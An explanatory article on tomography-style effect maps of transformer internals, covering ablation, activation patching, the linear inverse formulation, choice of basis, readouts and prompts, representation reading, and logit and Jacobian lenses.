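# Tomography-style maps of neural network internals

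## What a tomographic map of a neural network is

A tomographic map of a neural network is an estimate of how much each of the network's internal parts contributes to a particular output. Such maps belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. To make one, an experimenter usually changes some of the parts while the network is running, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this with other parts. The experimenter then calculates which individual effects would together account for all the measured changes.

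The name comes from medicine. A CT scanner sends X-rays through a body from many angles. Each detector reading gives only the total absorbed along one line, so no single reading can locate a tumour. A computer combines thousands of readings along crossing lines to calculate the density at every point. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem because the analyst knows how the hidden quantities produce the measurements and has to work out those quantities from the measurements.

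### From computer networks to neural networks

Statisticians applied the idea to computer networks in the 1990s. Vardi coined the term "network tomography" in 1996 because the new problem resembled medical tomography (Castro, Coates and colleagues, 2004, *Network Tomography*). A network operator wants to know how much traffic flows from each origin to each destination. Machines along the way count the packets that pass (the small pieces into which computers break a file before sending it), but each count combines the traffic of many origin–destination pairs, and inspecting the address on every packet would be impractical. Castro and colleagues write the relation as $Y = AX + \varepsilon$, where $Y$ holds the counts, $X$ the unknown flows and $\varepsilon$ the noise. The table $A$, usually made up of zeros and ones, records which flows pass which counter.

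There are normally far more unknown flows than counts. A network of 10 nodes has 90 ordered pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. An analyst must therefore either settle for certain sums of flows or add an assumption. Vardi assumed that the flows follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so that fluctuations in the counts supply extra equations. This worked in theory, but *Network Tomography* (Lawrence, Michailidis and colleagues, 2005) reports that traffic on real high-speed networks did not fit such assumptions well, which made the estimates worse.

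Lawrence and colleagues call this passive tomography because it relies on existing traffic. In active tomography, the investigator sends probe packets from the edge of the network and uses their losses and delays to infer the condition of the links inside. Probes sent to one receiver at a time cannot determine the condition of every link. Probes sent to several receivers at once can, because the copies share the first part of the route and then separate. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the loss rate of every link in a tree-shaped network can be recovered if and only if the probes reach all the receivers and at least one probe splits at each internal junction. If no probe splits at a junction, the links before and after it always appear together in the data, so nobody can tell which one dropped a packet, and the same problem arises in neural networks.

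A neural network's interior is much less hidden than a body's or the Internet's, because a researcher who has the weights can record every number the network computes. The effect of each part on the output is still hidden, because no recorded number gives it directly.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the design behind current large language models. A transformer first divides a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3).

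The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

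Each layer has several attention heads and an MLP block. The heads work in parallel, copying information from some token positions to others, and each adds its own output to the stream. The MLP block then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts those into probabilities for the next token. From here on, "part" means any unit that an experimenter can read or change separately, whether a whole layer, a head, an MLP block or something smaller. A part's activation consists of the numbers it produces on a given input.

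Since the final vector is a sum, so is each logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes each logit as one contribution from every head and every MLP block, plus one from the original token. This sum is not yet a tomographic map, because it covers only what each part adds directly to the final vector. A head in layer 3 also alters what every later layer receives, and the later layers respond nonlinearly. To find the head's total effect, an experimenter has to change the head and rerun the rest of the network.

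### Reading, ablating and patching

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) uses the prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the next word should be Bob. An experiment needs a single number to measure, called the readout. Here it is the logit of Bob minus the logit of Alice. If this difference is 1.5, Bob is about four and a half times as probable as Alice. The difference is more useful than either logit alone because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

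Reading means recording activations without changing them. A researcher could run many prompts of this form, record one head's activation each time, and train a probe, a simple model that predicts from the activation which name occurred twice. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a probe's success shows that the information is present in the activation but gives no evidence that the network uses it.

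Perturbing means changing an activation and watching the readout. In ablation, the experimenter replaces the head's output with something uninformative, such as zeros or its average over many prompts. If the margin drops from 1.5 to 0.9, removing the head lowered it by 0.6 logits. In patching, the replacement comes from a run on a different input. For example, the experimenter might run the same sentence with "Bob gave a book to" at the end, for which the right answer is Alice. They would save the head's output from that run and insert it into the original run. A shift towards Alice means the head's output differs between the two sentences in a way that affects the answer.

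Both operations leave the prompt and the weights unchanged. *APEX* (2026), which probes networks by adding noise to their activations, contrasts this approach with changing the input, which can only reach internal states that some input produces, and with changing the weights, which yields a different model.

Researchers often use reading and perturbing together. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examines questions that a language model answers correctly until someone rewords them without changing their meaning. Its reading step converts the state at each layer into a provisional next-token prediction to find the first layer where the predictions for the original and reworded versions differ. In the perturbing steps, the experimenters either patch in activations from the original question or set the output of the attention or MLP part to zero, one layer at a time, and check whether the correct answer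 returns. The reading step can locate where the two runs diverge, but only the perturbing steps can show that a change there changes the answer.

### The equation

An experimenter who perturbs several parts at once gets back one number, to which all of those parts may have contributed. Erramilli states the problem of sorting out the contributions in the form that network tomography uses:

$$\tilde{y} = Ax + w$$

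The unknown $x$ is the effect map, which has one entry for each part. Each row of $A$ is a mask that records how much one measurement changes each part, with zero for parts it leaves unchanged. The list $\tilde{y}$ holds the measured responses. Each response is the change in the readout divided by the overall size of the intervention, so that responses to large and small interventions are in the same units. The term $w$ is whatever the linear prediction $Ax$ doesn't capture.

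Take two heads, numbered 2 and 5, and let the response be the fall in the Bob–Alice margin. The first measurement removes head 2 completely and reduces head 5 by half. The second does the reverse. Suppose that the margin falls by 0.7 the first time and by 0.2 the second, and that $w$ is zero:

$$x_2 + 0.5\,x_5 = 0.7$$
$$0.5\,x_2 + x_5 = 0.2$$

Neither response shows the effect of a single head, but the two equations have only one solution, $x_2 = 0.8$ and $x_5 = -0.2$. Removing head 2 lowers the margin by 0.8, and removing head 5 raises it by 0.2, so head 5 was reducing the right answer's margin.

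The proportions removed affect how sensitive the estimates are to measurement error. If the first measurement had removed both heads completely, and the second had removed all of head 2 and 90 per cent of head 5, the two equations would still have a unique solution, but an error of 0.1 in the first response would shift the estimate for head 5 by a full logit. With the original masks, the same error shifts it by less than 0.07. If both measurements change the two heads by equal amounts, the second equation repeats the first, and the data determine only the sum of the effects, 0.6. Effects of 0.8 and −0.2 fit, and so do 0.3 and 0.3, or 5 and −4.4. A wrong answer that fits the measurements as well as the right one is called an alias. As Erramilli points out, no algorithm can remove this alias, because the two heads have identical columns in $A$. Running more prompts through the same masks makes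 the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't resolve the ambiguity. That requires a mask that changes the two heads by different amounts, just as the Internet probes had to split somewhere.

Why should a sum of separate effects describe a nonlinear network at all? Erramilli's justification is the standard one from calculus. Let $f$ be the readout as a function of the activations $h$, let $D$ hold the direction in which each part is to move, and let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the push. A mask $a$ then moves the activations by $\varepsilon Da$, and for a smooth $f$

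$$\frac{f(h + \varepsilon Da) - f(h)}{\varepsilon} = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n + \text{(curvature)},$$

where $x_i$ is the slope of the readout along the direction of part $i$. The slopes add up exactly, and the curvature term shrinks as the push gets smaller. In practice one averages both sides over many prompts. So the equation describes the network's response in the neighbourhood of its ordinary activations, and makes no claim that the network as a whole is linear. For a complete ablation, which is not a small push, the additive description is a hypothesis that needs testing.

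Several familiar techniques are special cases. Patching one part at a time gives each row of $A$ a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each response is the effect of one part. A gradient calculation gives all the slopes at once, so no inversion is needed. Masks that change many parts together do require an inversion, but they can take fewer runs if only a few parts matter.

### Two methods that share the name

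The word "tomography" already had another use in this field. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced linear artificial tomography, which compares activations on contrasting prompts to find a direction that represents a concept. Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025) class it as a representation-reading method in *L2V-CoT*. Linear artificial tomography measures the network without changing it and produces a direction, whereas Erramilli's mechanistic tomography produces a list of effects. Erramilli notes the coincidence of names and considers network tomography the closer relative. Mechanistic tomography is a recent proposal by a single author. Erramilli describes its recovery mathematics as classical; the proposal mainly adds a common notation, along with an analysis of the error term and of how to test a map. Medical vocabulary is also spreading in other work, such as *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026),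 which presents a set of diagnostic tools as "Neural MRI", including an "information flow tractography".

### Where the comparison with imaging fails

An X-ray does not change the density of the tissue it passes through, so a reading from one angle does not affect the next. Castro and colleagues set a similar requirement for Internet probes, which must not significantly distort the state of the network. A perturbation experiment on a neural network cannot meet this requirement, because it disturbs the network and measures the resulting change in the readout.

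The consequences show up in $w$. In a textbook inverse problem the error is independent noise that arrives after the investigator has chosen the measurements. Erramilli's bound on the error has a different shape:

$$|w| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Da\rVert^2 + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu$$

The first term comes from curvature, which $L$ limits; $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts. The second is error in the raw response, magnified by the division by $\varepsilon$, and $\nu$ is the remaining sampling error. The mask $a$ appears in the first term and can also affect the other two. The choice of a row of $A$ therefore also determines how far the network is pushed from its normal operation, and so how wrong the linear prediction may be.

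Suppose that head 5 only cancels some of what head 2 adds in favour of Bob. Removing head 2 alone lowers the margin by 0.8 and removing head 5 alone raises it by 0.2, so the additive prediction for removing both is a fall of 0.6. But head 5 has nothing to cancel once head 2 is gone, so removing both lowers the margin by 0.8. The 0.2 difference is an interaction between the heads, and averaging won't remove it because it recurs every time the experimenter applies that mask. In real networks, later parts can also compensate for an intervention. Ferrando and colleagues describe cases where the readout barely changes for this reason, even though the ablated part normally contributes a lot to it.

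If a perturbation is too large, it no longer reveals how the network processes a particular input. *APEX* finds that under heavy noise, a network's outputs stop depending on the input and instead reflect general properties of the model. A map made from such measurements would describe the network reasonably well, but it wouldn't show how the network processes the Alice and Bob example.

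## Choosing the parts, the change, the output and the prompts

Every entry in an effect map depends on four choices: which parts the experimenter changes, what replaces their normal activations, which number serves as the readout, and which prompts are run. In the Alice and Bob example, head 5 has an effect of −0.2 for one kind of replacement, one readout and one kind of sentence. A different replacement could make the effect zero or reverse its sign. Erramilli recommends fixing these choices before measuring, along with the size of the change and the purpose of the map. Otherwise an experimenter can try several settings and keep whichever gives the tidiest map.

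### The parts

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 48 layers, 1,200 attention heads and 307,200 neurons. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP block that produces one number at each token position. It adds that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

Ablating each layer in turn takes only 48 runs, but it can miss effects that cancel within a layer. If one head raises the margin by 0.8 and another in the same layer lowers it by 0.8, ablating the layer may show no effect. Ablating neurons one by one gives finer detail but takes 307,200 runs, and many of the individual effects will be too small to tell from noise. Checking for interactions between neurons means testing about 47 billion pairs.

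A part can also be a direction in the residual stream, and the experimenter then pushes the activation along it. Directions are flexible, but Erramilli warns that pushing along one can steer the output even if the network doesn't use that direction to represent the concept in question.

A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions at once. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation $h$ from a short list of ingredients:

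$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d s + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat h$ towards $h$ while keeping most entries of $s$ at zero. Each entry of $s$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature adds to $\hat h$. Features usually far outnumber the entries of $h$, because researchers built these tools to undo superposition. Superposition is the supposed tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The reconstruction is imperfect, and a map of features leaves out the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ because it belongs to no feature.

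The choice of basis matters even when two bases describe the activations equally well. If two neurons have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ and the readout is $h_1 + h_2$, both neurons matter equally. The same activations can be written as $u = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The readout is then $\sqrt{2}\,u$, so only $u$ affects it. A change of basis can also create or remove interactions. A readout of $h_1^2 - h_2^2$ is a sum of separate contributions from the two neurons, but it also equals $2uv$, where changing $u$ has no effect if $v$ is zero.

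For this reason Erramilli treats the basis as a hypothesis the experimenter brings to the measurements. He supports this with compiled programs in which the same computation needs interaction terms in one basis and none in another. A poor basis tends to give a map with many small effects and no large ones. Another sign of a poor basis is that the map still mispredicts held-out interventions after the experimenter adds interaction terms.

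### Is there a correct set of parts?

Rotating the axes of the residual stream doesn't change the network's outputs if the normalisation steps and every weight that reads from or writes to the stream are adjusted to match. The architecture therefore gives no special status to the stream's individual coordinates, but it does to neurons, because the MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately and rotating the neuron axes would change the result. This doesn't show that each neuron stands for something a person could name.

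In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder features are not the unique, complete list of smallest units that many researchers had hoped for. To test completeness, they stitched autoencoders together, moving features from a larger one into a smaller one, and found that the smaller one had been missing information. To test whether features are the smallest units, they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Features from a large autoencoder often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one. An effect map would therefore show one entry or several for the same piece of computation, depending on the size of the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for other units or choosing the size that suits the task.

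The case against using neurons as the parts of a map has weakened. In 2023 Nick Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that poor tools were largely to blame. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

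Part of the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent comes from switching models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The standard for "one meaning" is also disputed. Cammarata now describes a famous neuron in an early image model, which responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of V shapes. A language neuron that first responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which Cammarata counts as expansion into related meanings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the autoencoder study, thinks this definition is too loose. Cammarata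 accepts that the percentage depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

For an effect map, evidence of how neurons affect the output is more useful, and it depends less on anyone's labels. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent. So a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's predictive performance on a given input, although a small average rise could still hide serious damage to a few abilities. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, directly compared MLP neurons with autoencoder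 features and found that the neurons were as sparse a basis as the features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in two very different settings: when the text concerns the Gospel writer, and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts when judged by the inputs that activate it, and an automated description of those inputs doesn't mention John. Across their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

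Nanda's second objection, also reported by Hindustan Times, is that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron might do something quite different in combination with another. An additive map would miss such interactions even if every neuron in it were perfectly readable. Ablating single neurons can also understate their importance. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

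So no basis has been shown to be the correct one. Neurons are now a reasonable default for fine-grained maps, since they are already part of the network and using them introduces no reconstruction error. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, steering models with neurons also worked about as well as steering with trained methods, though neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Attention heads are still a better starting point for studying how names move between token positions, because they do the copying.

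### The change

Zero ablation is the simplest replacement, but zero may be a value the part never takes in normal use. Later layers learned to handle the activations that occurred in training, and training did not determine how they respond to other values.

Erramilli gives an example from a small transformer compiled from a program. Two groups of coordinates record whether a pattern has occurred, one for true and one for false, so one of them is always active in normal running. Setting both to zero creates a state that means neither true nor false. The test used $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Removing information alone should have lowered the score from 1 to about 0. The score fell to −0.05 in a version of the program that stored the result as a number, but to −0.51 in the true/false version. The impossible state caused the extra drop, so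 attributing the whole drop to the loss of the pattern detector would overstate the detector's contribution.

Mean ablation replaces a part's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps anything the part adds on every prompt, such as a constant offset that later layers depend on, and removes only what varies. The experimenter has to decide which prompts to average over. Averaging over sentences with the same template preserves everything those sentences share, so the ablation measures only the effect of what differs between them. The average can also be a value the part never produces. For example, a part that outputs either +3 or −3, equally often, has a mean of zero.

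The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a result. GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, has three Name Mover heads that write the right name in sentences like the Alice and Bob example, and two Negative Name Movers that suppress names which other heads are copying. Erramilli ablated them over eight versions of the task. With mean ablation, removing the three Name Movers lowered the right answer's margin by about 0.30. With zero ablation, the published figures imply that removing them raised it by about 0.12. (Removing all five heads raised the margin by 0.769, removing the Negative Name Movers alone raised it by 2.335, and the interaction lowered it by 1.681, which leaves a rise of 0.115 for the Name Movers.) A map based on zero ablation would therefore show the Name Movers working slightly against the right answer. The interactions between groups of heads, however, came out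 in the same order of size with both methods. Running both takes little extra work and helps show which results to trust.

Resampled ablation replaces the part's activation with its activation on another prompt chosen at random, and the experimenter averages the results over many draws. The network does produce each inserted value, but the combination may still be unnatural because the rest of the network is processing a different prompt. The replacement also adds information about the other prompt while removing information about this one. If the experimenter adds random noise instead, most random directions lead to activations that no prompt would produce.

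Patching from a matched prompt, such as the version of the sentence in which Bob gives the book, avoids most of these problems, but it misses heads that behave the same way in both sentences. For example, patching a head that detects that the sentence needs a name at the end changes nothing, even if the network can't do the task without that head. Ablation would show that the head matters. The two methods measure different things, so a head can score high on one and zero on the other.

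Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of such choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They found that using noise instead of matched prompts can change which parts of a model appear important, and recommended matched prompts because noise is more likely to disrupt the model's internal workings. Erramilli cites MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, as evidence that conclusions still depend on the target, the type of ablation and the metric.

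### The output

Zhang and Nanda also recommended the logit difference over probability as a readout, and an example shows why. If we consider only the two names, the probability of Bob is $1/(1 + e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the margin. Suppose ablating a head lowers $M$ by 0.6. On a prompt where the margin starts at 1.5, Bob's probability falls from 82 to 71 per cent. On a prompt where it starts at 5, the probability falls from 99.3 to 98.8 per cent. The margin changes by the same amount on both prompts, but the drop in probability is about twenty times smaller on the second.

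Measuring the output as a probability can also create interactions. Suppose the margin starts at 1.5 and removing either of two independent heads lowers it by 0.6. Removing one head lowers the probability by 10.7 percentage points, so adding the two effects predicts a fall of 21.3 points when both are removed. The actual fall is 24.3 points. The three-point difference comes entirely from the curve that converts logits into probabilities.

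Accuracy is an even cruder measure, since it changes only when the right answer becomes or stops being the model's top choice. None of the single ablations above would change it. Accuracy is the right final test if the goal is to learn which parts could make the model give a wrong answer, but it measures individual effects poorly. It also has no useful gradient, which rules out the mapping methods that need the least compute.

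The logit difference ignores all tokens except the two names, so "them" could become more likely than either name without changing the margin. It also misses effects outside the Alice and Bob task. Mean-ablating the Negative Name Movers raises Bob's margin by 2.27 logits, which makes these heads look like a defect, but on ordinary text such heads can make the model's confidence better match how often it is right.

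Some behaviours have no single right token. To study refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli compares the log probability of four typical openings of a refusal with that of four openings of a compliant answer. This gives a continuous score without generating text or using another model as a judge. The score would misclassify a reply that opens with an apology and then complies.

### The prompts

Each entry in an effect map is an average over prompts. If the network relies entirely on head A for half the prompts, with an effect of 1.0, and entirely on head B for the other half, the map shows 0.5 for each head, as if both contributed equally on every prompt. Opposite effects can cancel out. For example, a head that favours whichever name comes first might have an effect of +0.8 on the output "Bob" when the sentence begins "When Bob and Alice went to the store" and −0.8 when Alice comes first. Its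 average effect over a balanced set of prompts is then zero.

A map averaged over different kinds of prompts can mislead, and running more prompts from the same mixture only makes the misleading average more precise. It is better to compute a separate map for each kind of prompt and compare them. If the maps agree, they can safely be pooled. In the GPT-2 small study, Erramilli used four sentence frames, each with the names in both orders, and 128 pairs of names throughout. A map from a single template avoids mixing kinds of prompts but may hold only for that template.

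### A worked declaration

Erramilli's main test bed is a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Two hidden Markov models generate the language's tokens. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a hidden state that changes from step to step with fixed probabilities. At each step, it produces a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the state.

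Probability theory gives the best possible inference exactly. Suppose a process has two states, stays in its current state nine times out of ten, and emits the symbol "a" with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. An observer who starts with even odds and sees an "a" should believe in state 1 with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73.$$

The state may switch before the next symbol, which lowers the probability to $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.1 \approx 0.68$. A second "a" raises it to 0.85. For natural language, nobody can calculate what probabilities a model should assign after each word.

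The two processes run independently. An intervention should change the belief about the first process (the target) without changing the belief about the second (the nuisance). The trained transformer predicted tokens as well as exact inference allows, and a linear probe recovered the target belief from its activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

The parts are 32 coordinates, each combining one layer with one token position. This basis is coarse, since everything a layer does at a position counts as a single part, but it lets an experimenter patch all 32 one at a time and use the result as a reference for methods that need less compute.

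The change is a push along a direction that Erramilli estimates once for each part and then keeps fixed. Its overall size, $\varepsilon$, is 5 or 8. To interpret that number, the reader also needs to know how the push is divided among several parts. Under one convention that Erramilli describes, a mask that selects $k$ parts moves each by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. With eight parts and $\varepsilon = 8$, each moves by about 2.8. If each moved by the full 8 instead, and the directions were at right angles and of equal length, the activations would move almost three times as far overall, so the linear prediction would be less reliable.

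There is a formula for the best size. In the error bound given earlier, the curvature term grows with $\varepsilon$ and the term $\tau/\varepsilon$ shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{L\kappa^2}},$$

where $\kappa^2$ is the largest mean squared distance that any mask in the design moves the activations when $\varepsilon = 1$. Erramilli didn't estimate $L$ or $\tau$ for this network, so the formula played no part in choosing 5 and 8. The two sizes serve as an easier and a harder test, because gradients predict the response to the smaller push better.

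The prompts are sequences from the same two processes, in three independently generated batches of 256, so that a result that depends on one lucky batch will differ between batches. The paper doesn't name the readout for the 32-part map, or say how the 32 coordinates divide between layers and positions. Either the probe's estimate of the target belief or the logit difference between two tokens would be a reasonable readout, but they could give different maps.

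## Reading a concept at every layer without changing the network

An experimenter can also make a map without ablation, patching or pushing. They run a text through the network, record the residual stream at every layer and token position, and turn each recorded vector into either a concept score or a short list of words. The resulting grid of layers and tokens shows where the activations carry information about the concept. It is not an effect map, because its entries don't measure effects on a readout, but it takes little compute to make and can help experimenters decide where to try an intervention.

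### Linear artificial tomography

Linear artificial tomography, from Zou and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023), produces a grid of scores. To map honesty, the experimenter writes pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, the other a dishonest person, and both continue with the same statement. The experimenter records a layer's activation at the same token in each prompt and subtracts one from the other, which removes most of what the prompts share, such as the topic. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, which the experimenter takes as the honesty direction for that layer.

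Suppose that a layer's vector has only two numbers, and that four pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 3), honest minus dishonest. Each difference is the sum of (2, 2), which all the pairs share, and a leftover of (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which comes from something else, such as the wording. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average. Here that would remove (2, 2), the very thing the experimenter is looking for, and leave only the leftovers. Zou and colleagues get round this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The list becomes (3, 1), (−3, −1), (1, 3), (−1, −3), which averages zero. The squared lengths along the diagonal (1, 1) now add up to 32, against 8 along (1, −1), so the method returns

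$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1) \approx (0.71,\ 0.71).$$

The method leaves the sign of $v$ open, so the experimenter chooses the one that gives honest prompts the higher scores.

To score a new text, the experimenter subtracts the average training activation from each token's activation and takes the dot product with $v$. If the average is (5, 5), a token with activation (6, 7) scores $0.71 \times 1 + 0.71 \times 2 \approx 2.1$, and a token with activation (4, 2) scores about −2.8. The experimenter repeats this at every layer, using that layer's own direction and average, to fill in the grid.

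Zou and colleagues applied the method to open models of the time, such as LLaMA-2. The honesty grid marked many of the tokens at which a model was lying. They also tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness score gave better results than asking the model directly. Adding the honesty direction to the activations made models lie less, and subtracting it made them lie more, so the direction had some effect on behaviour. It's harder to tell what the direction represents, because the two prompts differ in whether they ask the model to play a dishonest character. A low score could reflect the role-play even when the statement is true.

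In later comparisons, the extraction step did worse than a simpler method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, ICML 2025) tested how well various methods detect 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. It measured the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Linear artificial tomography averaged about 0.71, while subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it reached about 0.94.

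The two-number example shows one way this can happen. If the leftovers grow to (3, −3) and (−3, 3), the differences become (5, −1) and (−1, 5). Their average is still (2, 2), so the simple method finds the right direction. But the squared lengths now add up to 72 along (1, −1) and only 32 along (1, 1), so principal component analysis returns the direction of the wording. *AxBench* also found that an instruction in the prompt steered a model's output better than any of the directions did.

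### Decoding each layer into words

Linear artificial tomography requires the experimenter to name the concept in advance. Lens methods avoid this by using the network's own vocabulary. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist published the first, the logit lens, in 2020. It converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer straight into logits, as the network normally does only after the last layer. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the network would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This works because every layer adds to the same stream, and networks often tolerate the removal of a layer. It works poorly in early layers, where the network may represent a word with a different direction than it does at the end.

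The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by training a separate linear conversion for each layer to match the network's final prediction. But if the network works out an answer in two steps, a conversion trained this way may list the answer while the network is still on the first step.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, calculate the conversion from slopes instead. Their Jacobian lens is

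$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give how fast each number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes slightly. $\mathbb{E}$ averages these matrices over positions and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates what it typically contributes to the final stream, and the network's own last steps, $\mathrm{norm}$ and $W_U$, turn that estimate into token scores. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

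The average includes later positions, so the lens can list words that the network may produce later, even if it isn't about to produce them. The average also cancels inconsistent effects. If an activation raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average slope is zero and the word doesn't appear in the list.

Neel Nanda explains why slopes can reveal an intermediate step that a trained conversion skips, in a review included in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The trained conversion is a fitted line, so it captures everything that tends to accompany a concept, including whatever later layers compute from it. A slope measures the effect of a very small change in the activation, which is usually too weak to trigger that further computation.

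For example, let $s$ be the strength of "spider" in a middle layer, equal to 2 if the prompt implies a spider and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose later layers pass $s$ unchanged to the score for "spider", and add 4 to the score for "eight" whenever $s$ is above 1. A line fitted to many prompts gives "eight" 2 points for each unit of $s$. At $s = 2$, this method scores "eight" at 4 and "spider" at 2, so it ranks "eight" first. The Jacobian lens instead uses the effect of a tiny change in $s$. Around 0 or 2, such a change doesn't cross the threshold, so the slope is 0 for "eight" and 1 for "spider", and the lens lists "spider". Real networks have smoother thresholds, so the two methods separate the concepts less cleanly.

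### What the Jacobian lens found

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed one of the paper's prompts, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 listed 21, 42 and 49 in the order of the calculation. The number 42 reached the top of the list about 8 per cent of the network's depth after 21 did.

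To test whether the network uses these intermediate values, Gurnee and colleagues had to change them. The lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream. They measured how much of the "spider" direction and how much of the "ant" direction the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They also tested swaps on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing replacements at random from the same category. The model gave the answer that matched the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

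Swapping the intermediate, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "eight", by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the network uses the intermediate before it has the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some of "eight", and the swap worked by changing the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

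In a further experiment, the researchers found directions without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate. They then split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant lens directions at their normal values, the answer changed in only 6 per cent of prompts, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the lens directions in later layers.

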